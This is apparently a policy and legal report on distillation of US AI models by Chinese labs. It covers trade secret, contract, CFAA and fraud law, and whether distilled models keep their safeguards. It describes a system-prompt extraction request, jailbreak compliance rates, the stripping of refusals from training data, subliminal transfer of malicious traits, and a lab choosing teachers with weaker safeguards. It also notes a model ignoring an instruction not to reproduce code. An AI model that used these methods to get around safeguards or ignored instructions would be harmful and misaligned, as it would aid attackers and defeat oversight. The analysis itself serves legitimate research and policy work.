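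The claim would still depend on which model was involved. Anthropic let users read nearly all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 2025, so it could hardly call those traces secret. Claude 3.7 is one of the models that the American agencies accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling. Google said it had protected Gemini's reasoning from the campaign it described in February. If so, the distillers may not have acquired the secret. Whether anyone has obtained full traces is still disputed, but Sokhansanj agrees that obtaining them would change the case.

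Misuse of a trade secret can also be hard to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets that former xAI employees allegedly took. The judge dismissed it because xAI hadn't connected OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged theft. Had the case continued, xAI would have needed to show that OpenAI actually used the secrets, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a model's training. A developer whose traces leaked through its own API has an easier task, because acquiring a secret by improper means is enough for liability and its own logs would record the requests and the model's responses. It would need evidence from inside the rival company mainly to prove the extent of the harm.

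System prompts are easier to recognise as secrets because they are specific documents that people wrote. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, could have tested this in court. In 2025 it sued three competitors, Pathway Medical, Veracity Health and Doximity, accusing them of improperly extracting information from its system. OpenEvidence alleged that a co-founder of Pathway asked the system about an antibiotic and then told it to give up its "pr0mpt", spelled with a zero. Pathway replied that OpenEvidence hadn't identified any trade secret.

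None of the three suits produced a ruling on the question. OpenEvidence withdrew the first in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week later, it told a court it had settled the second, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Sokhansanj says observers found the trade secret claim highly questionable in a jailbreaking suit that settled before a court reached the merits. He doesn't name the suit, but the one against Veracity fits best.

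OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim against Doximity and relied instead on the CFAA, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, while Doximity denied all the accusations (何, 2026, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*). The trade secret claim may have been weak, but companies also drop such claims to avoid describing their secrets in court. The companies settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

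Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats it as an open question whether competitors can "readily ascertain" a system prompt by proper means. If anyone can extract the prompt by asking the model clever questions, a judge might well decide that competitors can. Even if the developer won, the ruling would do little to stop distillation. A system prompt can be valuable to a company like OpenEvidence, whose product depends on good instructions, but a student model can't learn to program from a few pages of instructions.

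### The law against free-riding

In International News Service v. Associated Press (1918), the US Supreme Court recognised a complaint much like the one AI companies make about free-riding. During the First World War, Britain and France barred International News Service from using their telegraph cables. The agency copied the Associated Press's war news from bulletin boards and early newspaper editions on the East Coast and sent it to its own customers, sometimes before western papers had printed the original reports. Although nobody owned the facts, the Court held that a competitor could not sell them while they were fresh, because the competitor was trying "to reap where it has not sown".

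That phrase fits distillation, but little of the ruling is still in force. In 1938 the Supreme Court abolished the general federal common law on which the ruling rested, so its rule survives only in states that have adopted it. Since 1978, federal law has also overridden state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims.

Then, in Feist v. Rural (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a publisher to copy listings from another company's telephone directory. It held that copyright rewards originality, not hard work. Feist was a copyright case and didn't overrule what remained of the 1918 decision. But a developer is now unlikely to succeed by arguing that it should own its model's answers because they were expensive to produce.

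In NBA v. Motorola (1997), the federal appeals court in New York set out when a "hot news" claim can still succeed. The information must be costly to gather and lose its value quickly, and the defendant must be a direct competitor who free-rides on the owner's work. The free-riding must also threaten the existence or quality of the owner's product.

A distiller of Claude may well be a free-riding competitor, and Claude's answers are costly to produce. But a proof or a corrected program is as useful next year as it is today. The test concerns the information that the defendant took, so it would not help Anthropic to argue that its lead over rivals is short-lived because new models become outdated within months. Anthropic would also have to show that distillation threatens Claude's existence or quality, which is hard to do while companies keep investing heavily in frontier models.

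A developer might be able to avoid the federal override. Federal law displaces state claims only over the kind of material that copyright deals with, and text without a human author may fall outside that category. If so, states would be freer to protect AI outputs than human writing, which would be strange. The courts haven't settled the point.

### Other countries

British law looks more favourable to developers. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a work that a computer generates without a human author can have copyright for 50 years. The law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author. That could be the company that built the model or the customer who wrote the prompt, and the customer might have the stronger claim, especially if the company's terms give away its rights. Lawyers also doubt whether such works can meet the modern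 test of originality, which requires an author's own creative choices. The British government has consulted on abolishing the rule.

The European Union gives database makers a right separate from copyright, which lasts 15 years. It prohibits repeatedly and systematically taking small parts of a database, so it would suit a case like Compulife's. It doesn't suit distillation well, because the maker must have invested in obtaining, checking or presenting existing data. The EU's top court ruled in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing fixtures, that money spent on creating the data doesn't count, and Claude creates its answers. The right also belongs only to EU residents and companies established in the EU, so an American developer would have to claim through a European subsidiary that had itself made the investment.

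Chinese courts have been more willing than American ones to protect AI products. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture, but gave it to the user who had written the prompts and adjusted the settings. In distillation, that approach would again favour the distiller, who writes the prompts.

Unfair-competition law is more promising for developers. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, sued the company behind a rival app over a filter that turned faces into comic-book characters. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling that the rival had competed unfairly by using a model with nearly the same structure and parameters as Douyin's, which is closer to stealing weights than to distillation.

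China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, comes closer to protecting a model's outputs. It forbids a business to use fraud or bypass technical controls to obtain and use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts the market. The law does not mention distillation, and a developer would have to persuade a Chinese judge that answers its model writes on request are data it "holds". But the fraud provision fits the use of false accounts better than anything in American copyright, patent or trade secret law, so Anthropic's best intellectual property claim against Alibaba might be one it would have to bring in China.

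## Are broken terms of service and fake accounts unlawful?

Training a competing model on Claude's or GPT's answers breaks the provider's terms of service. In the United States, that alone is probably a breach of contract and not a crime. The legal risk depends much more on how the distiller got access. A company that returns under false names after a provider has cut it off probably violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Lying to open an account, even a first one, may be wire fraud. No American court seems to have ruled on these questions in a distillation case, so these answers rely on cases about other kinds of computer systems.

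### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. They also limit use to the countries and regions Anthropic supports, which don't include China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company more than half owned by owners in an unsupported region, so Alibaba can't avoid the ban by using a subsidiary in Singapore.

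OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid ChatGPT users from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement contained a similar ban with two exceptions. Customers could train models that sort or classify data if they didn't distribute or sell those models, and they could fine-tune OpenAI's models through its service. The agreement also barred access from "outside of the Supported Countries and Territories". OpenAI's current business agreement dates from January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents.

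Google's general terms (2026) have the broadest ban, forbidding the use of AI-generated content from its services "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology", whether or not the result competes with Google. Read literally, they forbid a student from training a spam filter on 50 emails that Gemini wrote. For software developers, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibited only "models that compete with the Services" and allowed access only from "an available region". The ban on competing models was still in the terms in 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

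### What a contract claim is worth

A company that accepts these terms is bound by them even if it gives a false name, though the provider can cancel the contract because of the lie. To enforce the terms, the provider would have to prove who was behind the account, and the distiller's lawyers could challenge attributions that nobody outside the American companies has been able to test.

Anthropic's contract limits what the company could recover for a breach. The terms rule out claims for lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a distiller pays $2 million for Claude's answers in that period and uses them to take $50 million of business from Anthropic. Anthropic could recover at most $2 million for the breach, and nothing for the lost profits, which are its main complaint.

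False accounts would help Anthropic avoid the contract's liability cap. California law governs the contract for customers outside Europe. In New England Country Foods v. VanLaw (2025), California's Supreme Court held that companies can't use a contract to limit their liability for deliberate injury, but can limit it for a simple breach. Anthropic could therefore sue for fraud if a company lied to get access, and argue that the cap doesn't apply.

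OpenAI's lawyers seem to have anticipated the problem. In the May 2025 agreement, the bar on claiming lost profits didn't apply to claims against customers who broke the ban on competing models, and the cap on total damages didn't apply to wilful misconduct.

Even without a cap, the provider would have to prove its losses. Anthropic had no sales in China to lose, so it would have to show that customers elsewhere chose a model such as Qwen over Claude because of what Qwen had learned from Claude, and nobody has measured that.

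A court order may be more useful than damages. Both companies' terms send most disputes to private arbitration but let either side ask a court for an injunction. A judge could easily order a distiller to stop opening accounts. Ordering it to withdraw a finished model would be a much bigger step, because the answers obtained in breach of the terms may have been a small part of the training data.

### Could copyright or antitrust law override the ban?

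A distiller could argue that federal copyright law overrides the ban. The best recent authority for this is X Corp. v. Bright Data. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts, which X's terms prohibited. Judge Alsup dismissed the case in May 2024. X's users owned the copyright in their posts, and X had only a licence to use them. Alsup reasoned that X couldn't use its terms to run a "private copyright system" that conflicted with the one Congress had created. He considered X's claims about access to its computers separately, and rejected them because X hadn't alleged enough facts.

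Like X, AI providers don't own the text they want to control. But X was interfering with its users' rights, whereas Claude's answers usually have no copyright owner. A provider can argue that copyright law therefore doesn't apply to those answers. A distiller can reply that Congress meant text without copyright to be free for everyone.

Courts have ruled both ways in older cases. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a contract that limited the use of telephone listings, even though copyright probably didn't protect them. The judges reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against Genius, a website that had tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying song lyrics that Genius didn't own. A California court would probably enforce a ban on distillation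 against a paying customer who clicked "I agree", but a good lawyer could argue the other side.

An antitrust challenge looks weaker. Federal law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and California voids many contracts that stop people from doing business. Since Ixchel v. Biogen (2020), California's courts have judged restrictions between businesses by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A provider can argue that its ban on training rival models on its outputs protects its investment, and that developers can use open-weight models or their own data. If all the leading providers have the same ban, a developer can't buy training data from any of them, but similar terms don't by themselves prove that the companies conspired.

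Anthropic's wording is easier to challenge than OpenAI's because it covers more than training. It appears to bar a customer from using Claude to fix a competing chatbot's website, and the cost of developing Claude is a poor justification for that.

### Bought transcripts

Contracts are of little use against a company that buys transcripts of other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Monash Lens points out that a contract binds only the parties to it, which may not include the buyer.

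The seller may not have broken Anthropic's terms either. The terms treat outputs as the customer's own confidential information. They forbid customers to *access* Claude to train a competitor, or to help anyone else do so, but someone who buys last year's transcripts doesn't access Claude. Anthropic could argue that selling transcripts amounts to reselling the service, which its terms also forbid, but that reads the ban more broadly than its wording supports.

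Thomson Reuters could win against ROSS, which also got its training material from a contractor, because copyright binds people who never agreed to a contract. Anthropic has no equivalent right in Claude's answers.

The buyer faces more legal risk if it orders the transcripts in advance. Suppose it pays a reseller to put 10,000 chosen prompts to Claude and hand over the answers. Anthropic could sue the buyer for inducing the reseller to break its contract, if it could show that the buyer knew about the terms. A court might also treat the reseller as acting for the buyer. Proving either would require records of the deal, which Anthropic wouldn't have. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls bought conversations "an elusive vector", and they are hard to pursue in court as well as hard to detect.

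### When access breaks the CFAA

The CFAA punishes people who obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. Some courts used to hold that people exceeded their access whenever they used it for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, using a Claude account to train a rival model would be a federal crime.

The Supreme Court rejected this view in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because people exceed their authorised access only when they enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them. Their reasons don't matter. The judges compared the test to asking whether a gate is up or down. They warned that the government's reading would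 make it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook. But they didn't decide whether the gate must be technical, like a password, or can be a rule in a contract.

Sokhansanj concludes that breaking a provider's terms generally isn't unlawful by itself, and that the legal risk comes from evading the provider's attempt to cut off access. Three other cases help show which conduct is unlawful.

In hiQ v. LinkedIn, the start-up hiQ kept collecting public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in 2022 that this probably didn't violate the CFAA, because anyone could read the profiles without logging in. That reasoning doesn't apply to most distillers, who need an account or a key to use a closed model's API. hiQ still agreed later to a $500,000 judgment, after a trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user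 agreement, partly through fake profiles.

Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) is the closest precedent. Power ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and it used its customers' Facebook accounts with their permission. When Facebook sent a letter ordering Power to stop and blocked its IP address, Power switched addresses and carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms didn't in itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing to access Facebook after the letter did. It added that once a company has revoked permission, access isn't excused by "technological gamesmanship" or a third party's help, both of which proxy resellers offer distillers.

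In United States v. Cuomo, as Sokhansanj describes it, the defendants entered other people's credentials on a publicly accessible state website to reach protected records. The appeals court in New York upheld their convictions under the CFAA.

Suppose a start-up in Singapore, where Anthropic does sell Claude, goes through the following steps:

| Step | Contract | CFAA | Wire fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
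| It opens an account in its own name and trains a rival model on Claude's answers | Breach | Probably no violation | Probably none, unless it lied about its plans |
| Anthropic closes the account and tells it in writing to stay away | No new breach | Its permission ends | None |
| It returns under false names or through a reseller | Breach if it accepts the terms again | Probable violation | Possible |
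| It uses stolen API keys | Depends on whether it accepted the terms | Very likely violation | Likely |

CFAA liability therefore probably begins at the third step. The start-up's best defence would be that Anthropic restored its access by accepting the new accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that researchers wouldn't violate the CFAA by creating fake accounts on job websites to test for discrimination, although they would break the websites' terms (Proskauer, *Creation of Fake Online Accounts to Study Algorithmic Bias Does Not Violate*). But no website had excluded those researchers, whereas the start-up knows that Anthropic has excluded it specifically, and it uses a false name to hide that it is the same company.

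The Chinese companies are a harder case because Anthropic never let them in. A prosecutor could say they started at the third step. Their lawyers could reply that a general ban on Chinese customers is only a contract term, and that the letter in Power Ventures was addressed to one company. Public accusations may also serve as notice. On 24 June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's complaint to senators. Alibaba had reason to know by then that Anthropic objected, yet Anthropic says the traffic continued into July. A formal letter to each company would be clearer evidence and cost almost nothing.

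The CFAA also lets victims sue, but only for certain losses. A provider must usually show at least $5,000 of loss in a year, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion. Losing customers to a better-trained rival doesn't count. Facebook ended up with less than $80,000 from Power. Ryanair sued Booking.com over automated collection of its fares and won a jury verdict in 2024, but the judge overturned it because the airline hadn't proved $5,000 of loss. A criminal conviction would be a greater threat, since offences committed for commercial advantage can bring up to five years in prison.

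### Wire fraud

Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by lying, and it carries up to 20 years in prison. It doesn't depend on whether the company was authorized to access the system, so it could apply to a Chinese company that lied when it opened its first account. But prosecutors would have to show that the company was trying to get property, and it isn't obvious what the property would be.

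Anthropic's right to choose its customers probably isn't property. In Ciminelli v. United States (2023), the Supreme Court ruled out fraud charges based only on depriving someone of information they needed to make a business decision. Claude's answers and the computing power that produces them are more likely to count as property, because Anthropic sells them. The strongest case may be for hidden reasoning traces, since the Court held in Carpenter v. United States (1987) that confidential business information can be property.

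Paying the full price might not be a defence to fraud. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), a contractor won painting jobs in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. Prosecutors hadn't shown that the contractor meant to cause the customer a financial loss, but the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions because the lie was important enough to affect the deal. A false address would meet that standard if Anthropic would have refused to serve a customer at the real address.

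The contractor got money, though, while a distiller gets text, so a court would have to accept that text with no copyright, written on request, was Anthropic's property before the distiller received it. The theory would also cover ordinary users in China who lie about where they live. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge them, but in Van Buren the Supreme Court was unwilling to read a criminal law so broadly that it covered millions of ordinary people.

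### The harm from false accounts

False accounts do harm even if nobody trains a model on the answers. If Anthropic bans someone for trying to write malware with Claude, but they can return through a reseller an hour later, the ban doesn't stop them. False accounts also let people get around Anthropic's limits on where it offers its models. A Chinese company that used false accounts only to debug its own software would weaken these controls as much as a distiller making the same number of requests.

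Distillation campaigns can harm third parties more directly. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report on Anthropic's September accusations, says that the campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. If this secondhand claim is true, the owners of the cards and keys may have paid for some of the distillation. That would be theft in the ordinary sense, and much easier to prosecute than the companies' use of Claude's answers.

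Resellers may also be better targets than distillers. One proxy network was linked to 20,000 of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American policy institute IAPS. Shutting down that network would have done more than winning a case against any one of its customers, at least until another network replaced it.

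### Why enforcement in China is hard

An American company can sue a Chinese one in California, but delivering the court papers may take many months because China requires foreign plaintiffs to go through a government office. The evidence of what the distiller did with the answers is in China, and Chinese law forbids companies from giving foreign courts data stored there without official approval. If the distiller never appears in court, the American company can win by default, but it still has to collect the money it is awarded.

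Chinese courts have recognised only a few American judgments. They are more used to enforcing foreign arbitration awards, because China has joined a treaty that requires it, so providers could benefit from the arbitration clauses in their terms. A Chinese court could still refuse to enforce an award on grounds of public policy. The lack of an extradition treaty between the two countries is an obstacle to criminal prosecution.

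American law is harder to enforce against some companies than others. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States, so an American court has some leverage over it. A start-up with no American assets has little to lose, unless its executives want to travel.

IAPS argues that detection alone won't deter distillers, because the companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms and the expected penalty was trivial. IAPS wants more government action, but its reasoning about contracts is sound. A company that loses an account can buy another, and Anthropic's cap on damages means that even a company that lost a lawsuit would pay little.

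As of early December 2026, no American provider appears to have sued any of the accused Chinese companies over distillation, and no prosecutor appears to have announced charges. OpenEvidence's suit against Doximity might have produced a useful ruling on the CFAA, but the two companies settled. Providers also have reasons to avoid court. They would have to explain how they identify fake accounts, which would help distillers hide, and a judge might rule that their ban on using outputs to train competing models is unenforceable.

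## Do distilled models lose safeguards and spread dangerous abilities?

A company that trains a model on Claude's answers doesn't get Claude's safeguards, and testers have found that several of the accused companies' models readily help with hacking. It is much less clear that distillation made those models dangerous. At least one company also had its model practise finding security flaws, and each company decided how much work to put into safety.

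In its February post, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and that the danger multiplies if their developers release them openly. The warning combines three claims:

1. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's refusals.
2. The student does inherit the teacher's dangerous skills.
3. The student's developer then releases it where nobody can monitor how people use it.

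Distillation does the full harm only if the distilled model lacks safeguards, has dangerous abilities such as hacking, and is released for others to run. A model that never refuses is fairly harmless if it can't hack, and one that can hack is easier to control if its developer keeps it on its own servers. Anthropic published no test results to support the February warning.

### Why the teacher's safeguards stay behind

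A closed model has safeguards both in its weights, which its developer trains to refuse certain requests, and in separate software. This software includes filters that check requests and answers, and systems that flag suspicious accounts. A distiller gets only text from the model, so it gets none of this software.

A distiller could copy a teacher model's refusals, because they are text like its other answers. If it sent Claude 10,000 requests for help with crimes and trained a student on the replies, the student would learn to refuse such requests. But distillers mostly send prompts that exercise the skills they want to copy. Suppose a company sends a teacher 100,000 programming problems, and the teacher refuses 200 of them because they look like hacking. The company keeps only the answers that contain a working program, which removes all the refusals. The student then trains on tens of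 thousands of helpful answers and no refusals. The Frontier Model Forum likewise expects distilled models to keep strong programming skills but learn "little, if any" of the teacher's safety training.

Training on harmless answers can even weaken refusals that a model already has. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are old, and a developer can restore refusals with more safety training, but the experiment shows how much refusals can weaken without it.

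Anthropic wrote in September that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to distilled models. This is true of the safeguard software and probably of most refusals. But a distilled model isn't necessarily unsafe, because its developer can add its own safeguards.

### Can caution pass to a student unnoticed?

Models can pick up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. If this happened between any two models, a student model trained on Claude's answers to programming problems might pick up some of Claude's caution.

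Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards.

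Harmful traits passed on in the same way. When the teacher tended to give malicious answers, a student trained only on the teacher's numbers gave such answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. A student trained on a normal model's numbers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models. For example, training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not give it the teacher's preferences. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters.

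A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is a small change that gave the teacher some trait. For any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that records how much each weight affects each output. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's, using squared error, changes the student's weights by aJᵀJd, where a is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and d is

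d · (aJᵀJd) = a|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so whatever the prompt is about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it closer. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer Jd, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

Later research found the effect fragile in some conditions and stronger in others. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced it to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too. But in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues modified the method so that it worked between different models.

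The researchers were trying to plant a trait, whereas a distiller who collects working programs is not trying to pass on Claude's caution. Chinese companies also mostly train their own base models, whose starting weights differ from Claude's. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to carry much of Claude's caution to their models. It is a bigger concern when a company distils one of its own models into another version of the same model, because a hidden fault could pass between them.

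### How the models respond to harmful requests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has tested several Chinese models. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models were behind on both performance and security. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

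Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

But GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of ten longer tasks that asked it to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nobody mentions a malicious purpose. It's hard for any developer to decide which of these requests a model should refuse, because defenders also write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious.

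Other testers got similar results with newer Chinese models:

| Model | Tester | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | The safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, a security research company | It refused none of the offensive tasks |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time |
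| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | It refused none of the hacking tasks, and AISI didn't need a jailbreak |

Anthropic's test warrants the most caution, because Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has accused it of distillation. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular's finding, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), is consistent with that result.

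CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, but tested GLM-5.2 with no added filters, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't get any. This is a fair comparison of what users can do, but a poor one of how well the companies trained their models to refuse, because the filters account for some of the difference.

None of these tests separates the effect of distillation from that of a company's own safety work. The American agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Zhipu of distillation, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's earlier models did, so distillation alone can't explain the difference. Measuring its effect on safeguards would take the same paired training runs as measuring its effect on ability, with identical safety training in both runs. Sokhansanj has proposed that CAISI study whether distillation transfers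 or removes safeguards.

Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to strengthen safeguards, and planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, Baptista and Chen reported. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them he believed no Chinese company had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. The later tests suggest that two weeks wasn't enough, or that Zhipu's safeguards covered too little.

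### How well the models can hack

In July 2026, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. They also used a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores:

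| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The testers switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would usually be harder to attack.

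Chinese models have usually been several months behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, was better still. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Testers disagree about how close it came to the American models. In Anthropic's tests, it produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability. NIST put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry used Epoch AI's index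 and found a slightly larger gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the attacks weren't identical. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. A test that measures only success would miss this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect.

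In December, AISI reported that Moonshot's newer open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5 on the institute's new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos never did. Differences this small could easily be luck, so the results don't show that Kimi is better. Neither model broke into the hardest network, though two of OpenAI's models have.

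### Did the hacking skill come from the teacher?

Filters on American models may keep the most dangerous skills out of distillers' data. In July, The Decoder suggested that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge, the data would contain few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block requests for them.

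Anthropic argues that the filters don't fully solve the problem, because distillation also passes on general reasoning. It says its research found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in hacking or biology even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. Its September report doesn't give the size of this effect. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes other research that found that fine-tuning open models on the outputs of safeguarded ones can recover some harmful ability.

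These accounts can both be true. A model that becomes better at programming will probably become somewhat better at hacking but could still lack the specialised skills that the filters hold back.

Direct copying doesn't easily explain how Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic said that it hadn't seen any attempt to distil Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. If Moonshot never had access to Mythos 5, it must have matched that ability in some other way. It could have used other American models or trained its own model on hacking problems. Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

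### The Zhipu case

The most specific public claim that a company distilled hacking skill concerns Zhipu. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers used public collections of software flaws to write capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then collected solutions from the best model of another leading American company, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

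Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to use Anthropic's stronger Fable model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. It says Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other company's model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". If this is right, Fable's safeguards hindered distillation as well as ordinary misuse, but Zhipu could avoid them by choosing a less protected teacher. Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting its newest safeguards as effective.

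Some of this fits what Zhipu has said publicly. The company trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu says on its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. Companies usually use distilled answers at that stage. In their September advisory, the agencies also accuse Zhipu of distilling American models, but this may not be independent evidence.

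Other parts are harder to check. Anthropic can see what Zhipu sent to Claude, but it doesn't explain how it knows what Zhipu did with another company's model. Anthropic may have recognised that model's answers when Zhipu asked Claude to mark them, or the other company may have shared its records. Anthropic also gives no figure for the hacking campaign alone, and its total for Zhipu is mostly requests to clean up reasoning traces.

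Even if every detail of the allegation is true, we still don't know how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from American models. Zhipu says the model scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploit tests. New distilled data could account for at most that improvement, and the model's own practice probably produced part of it. An earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.1, beat its alleged teacher, Opus 4.6, on Lebovic's private hacking test.

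### How much danger does distillation add?

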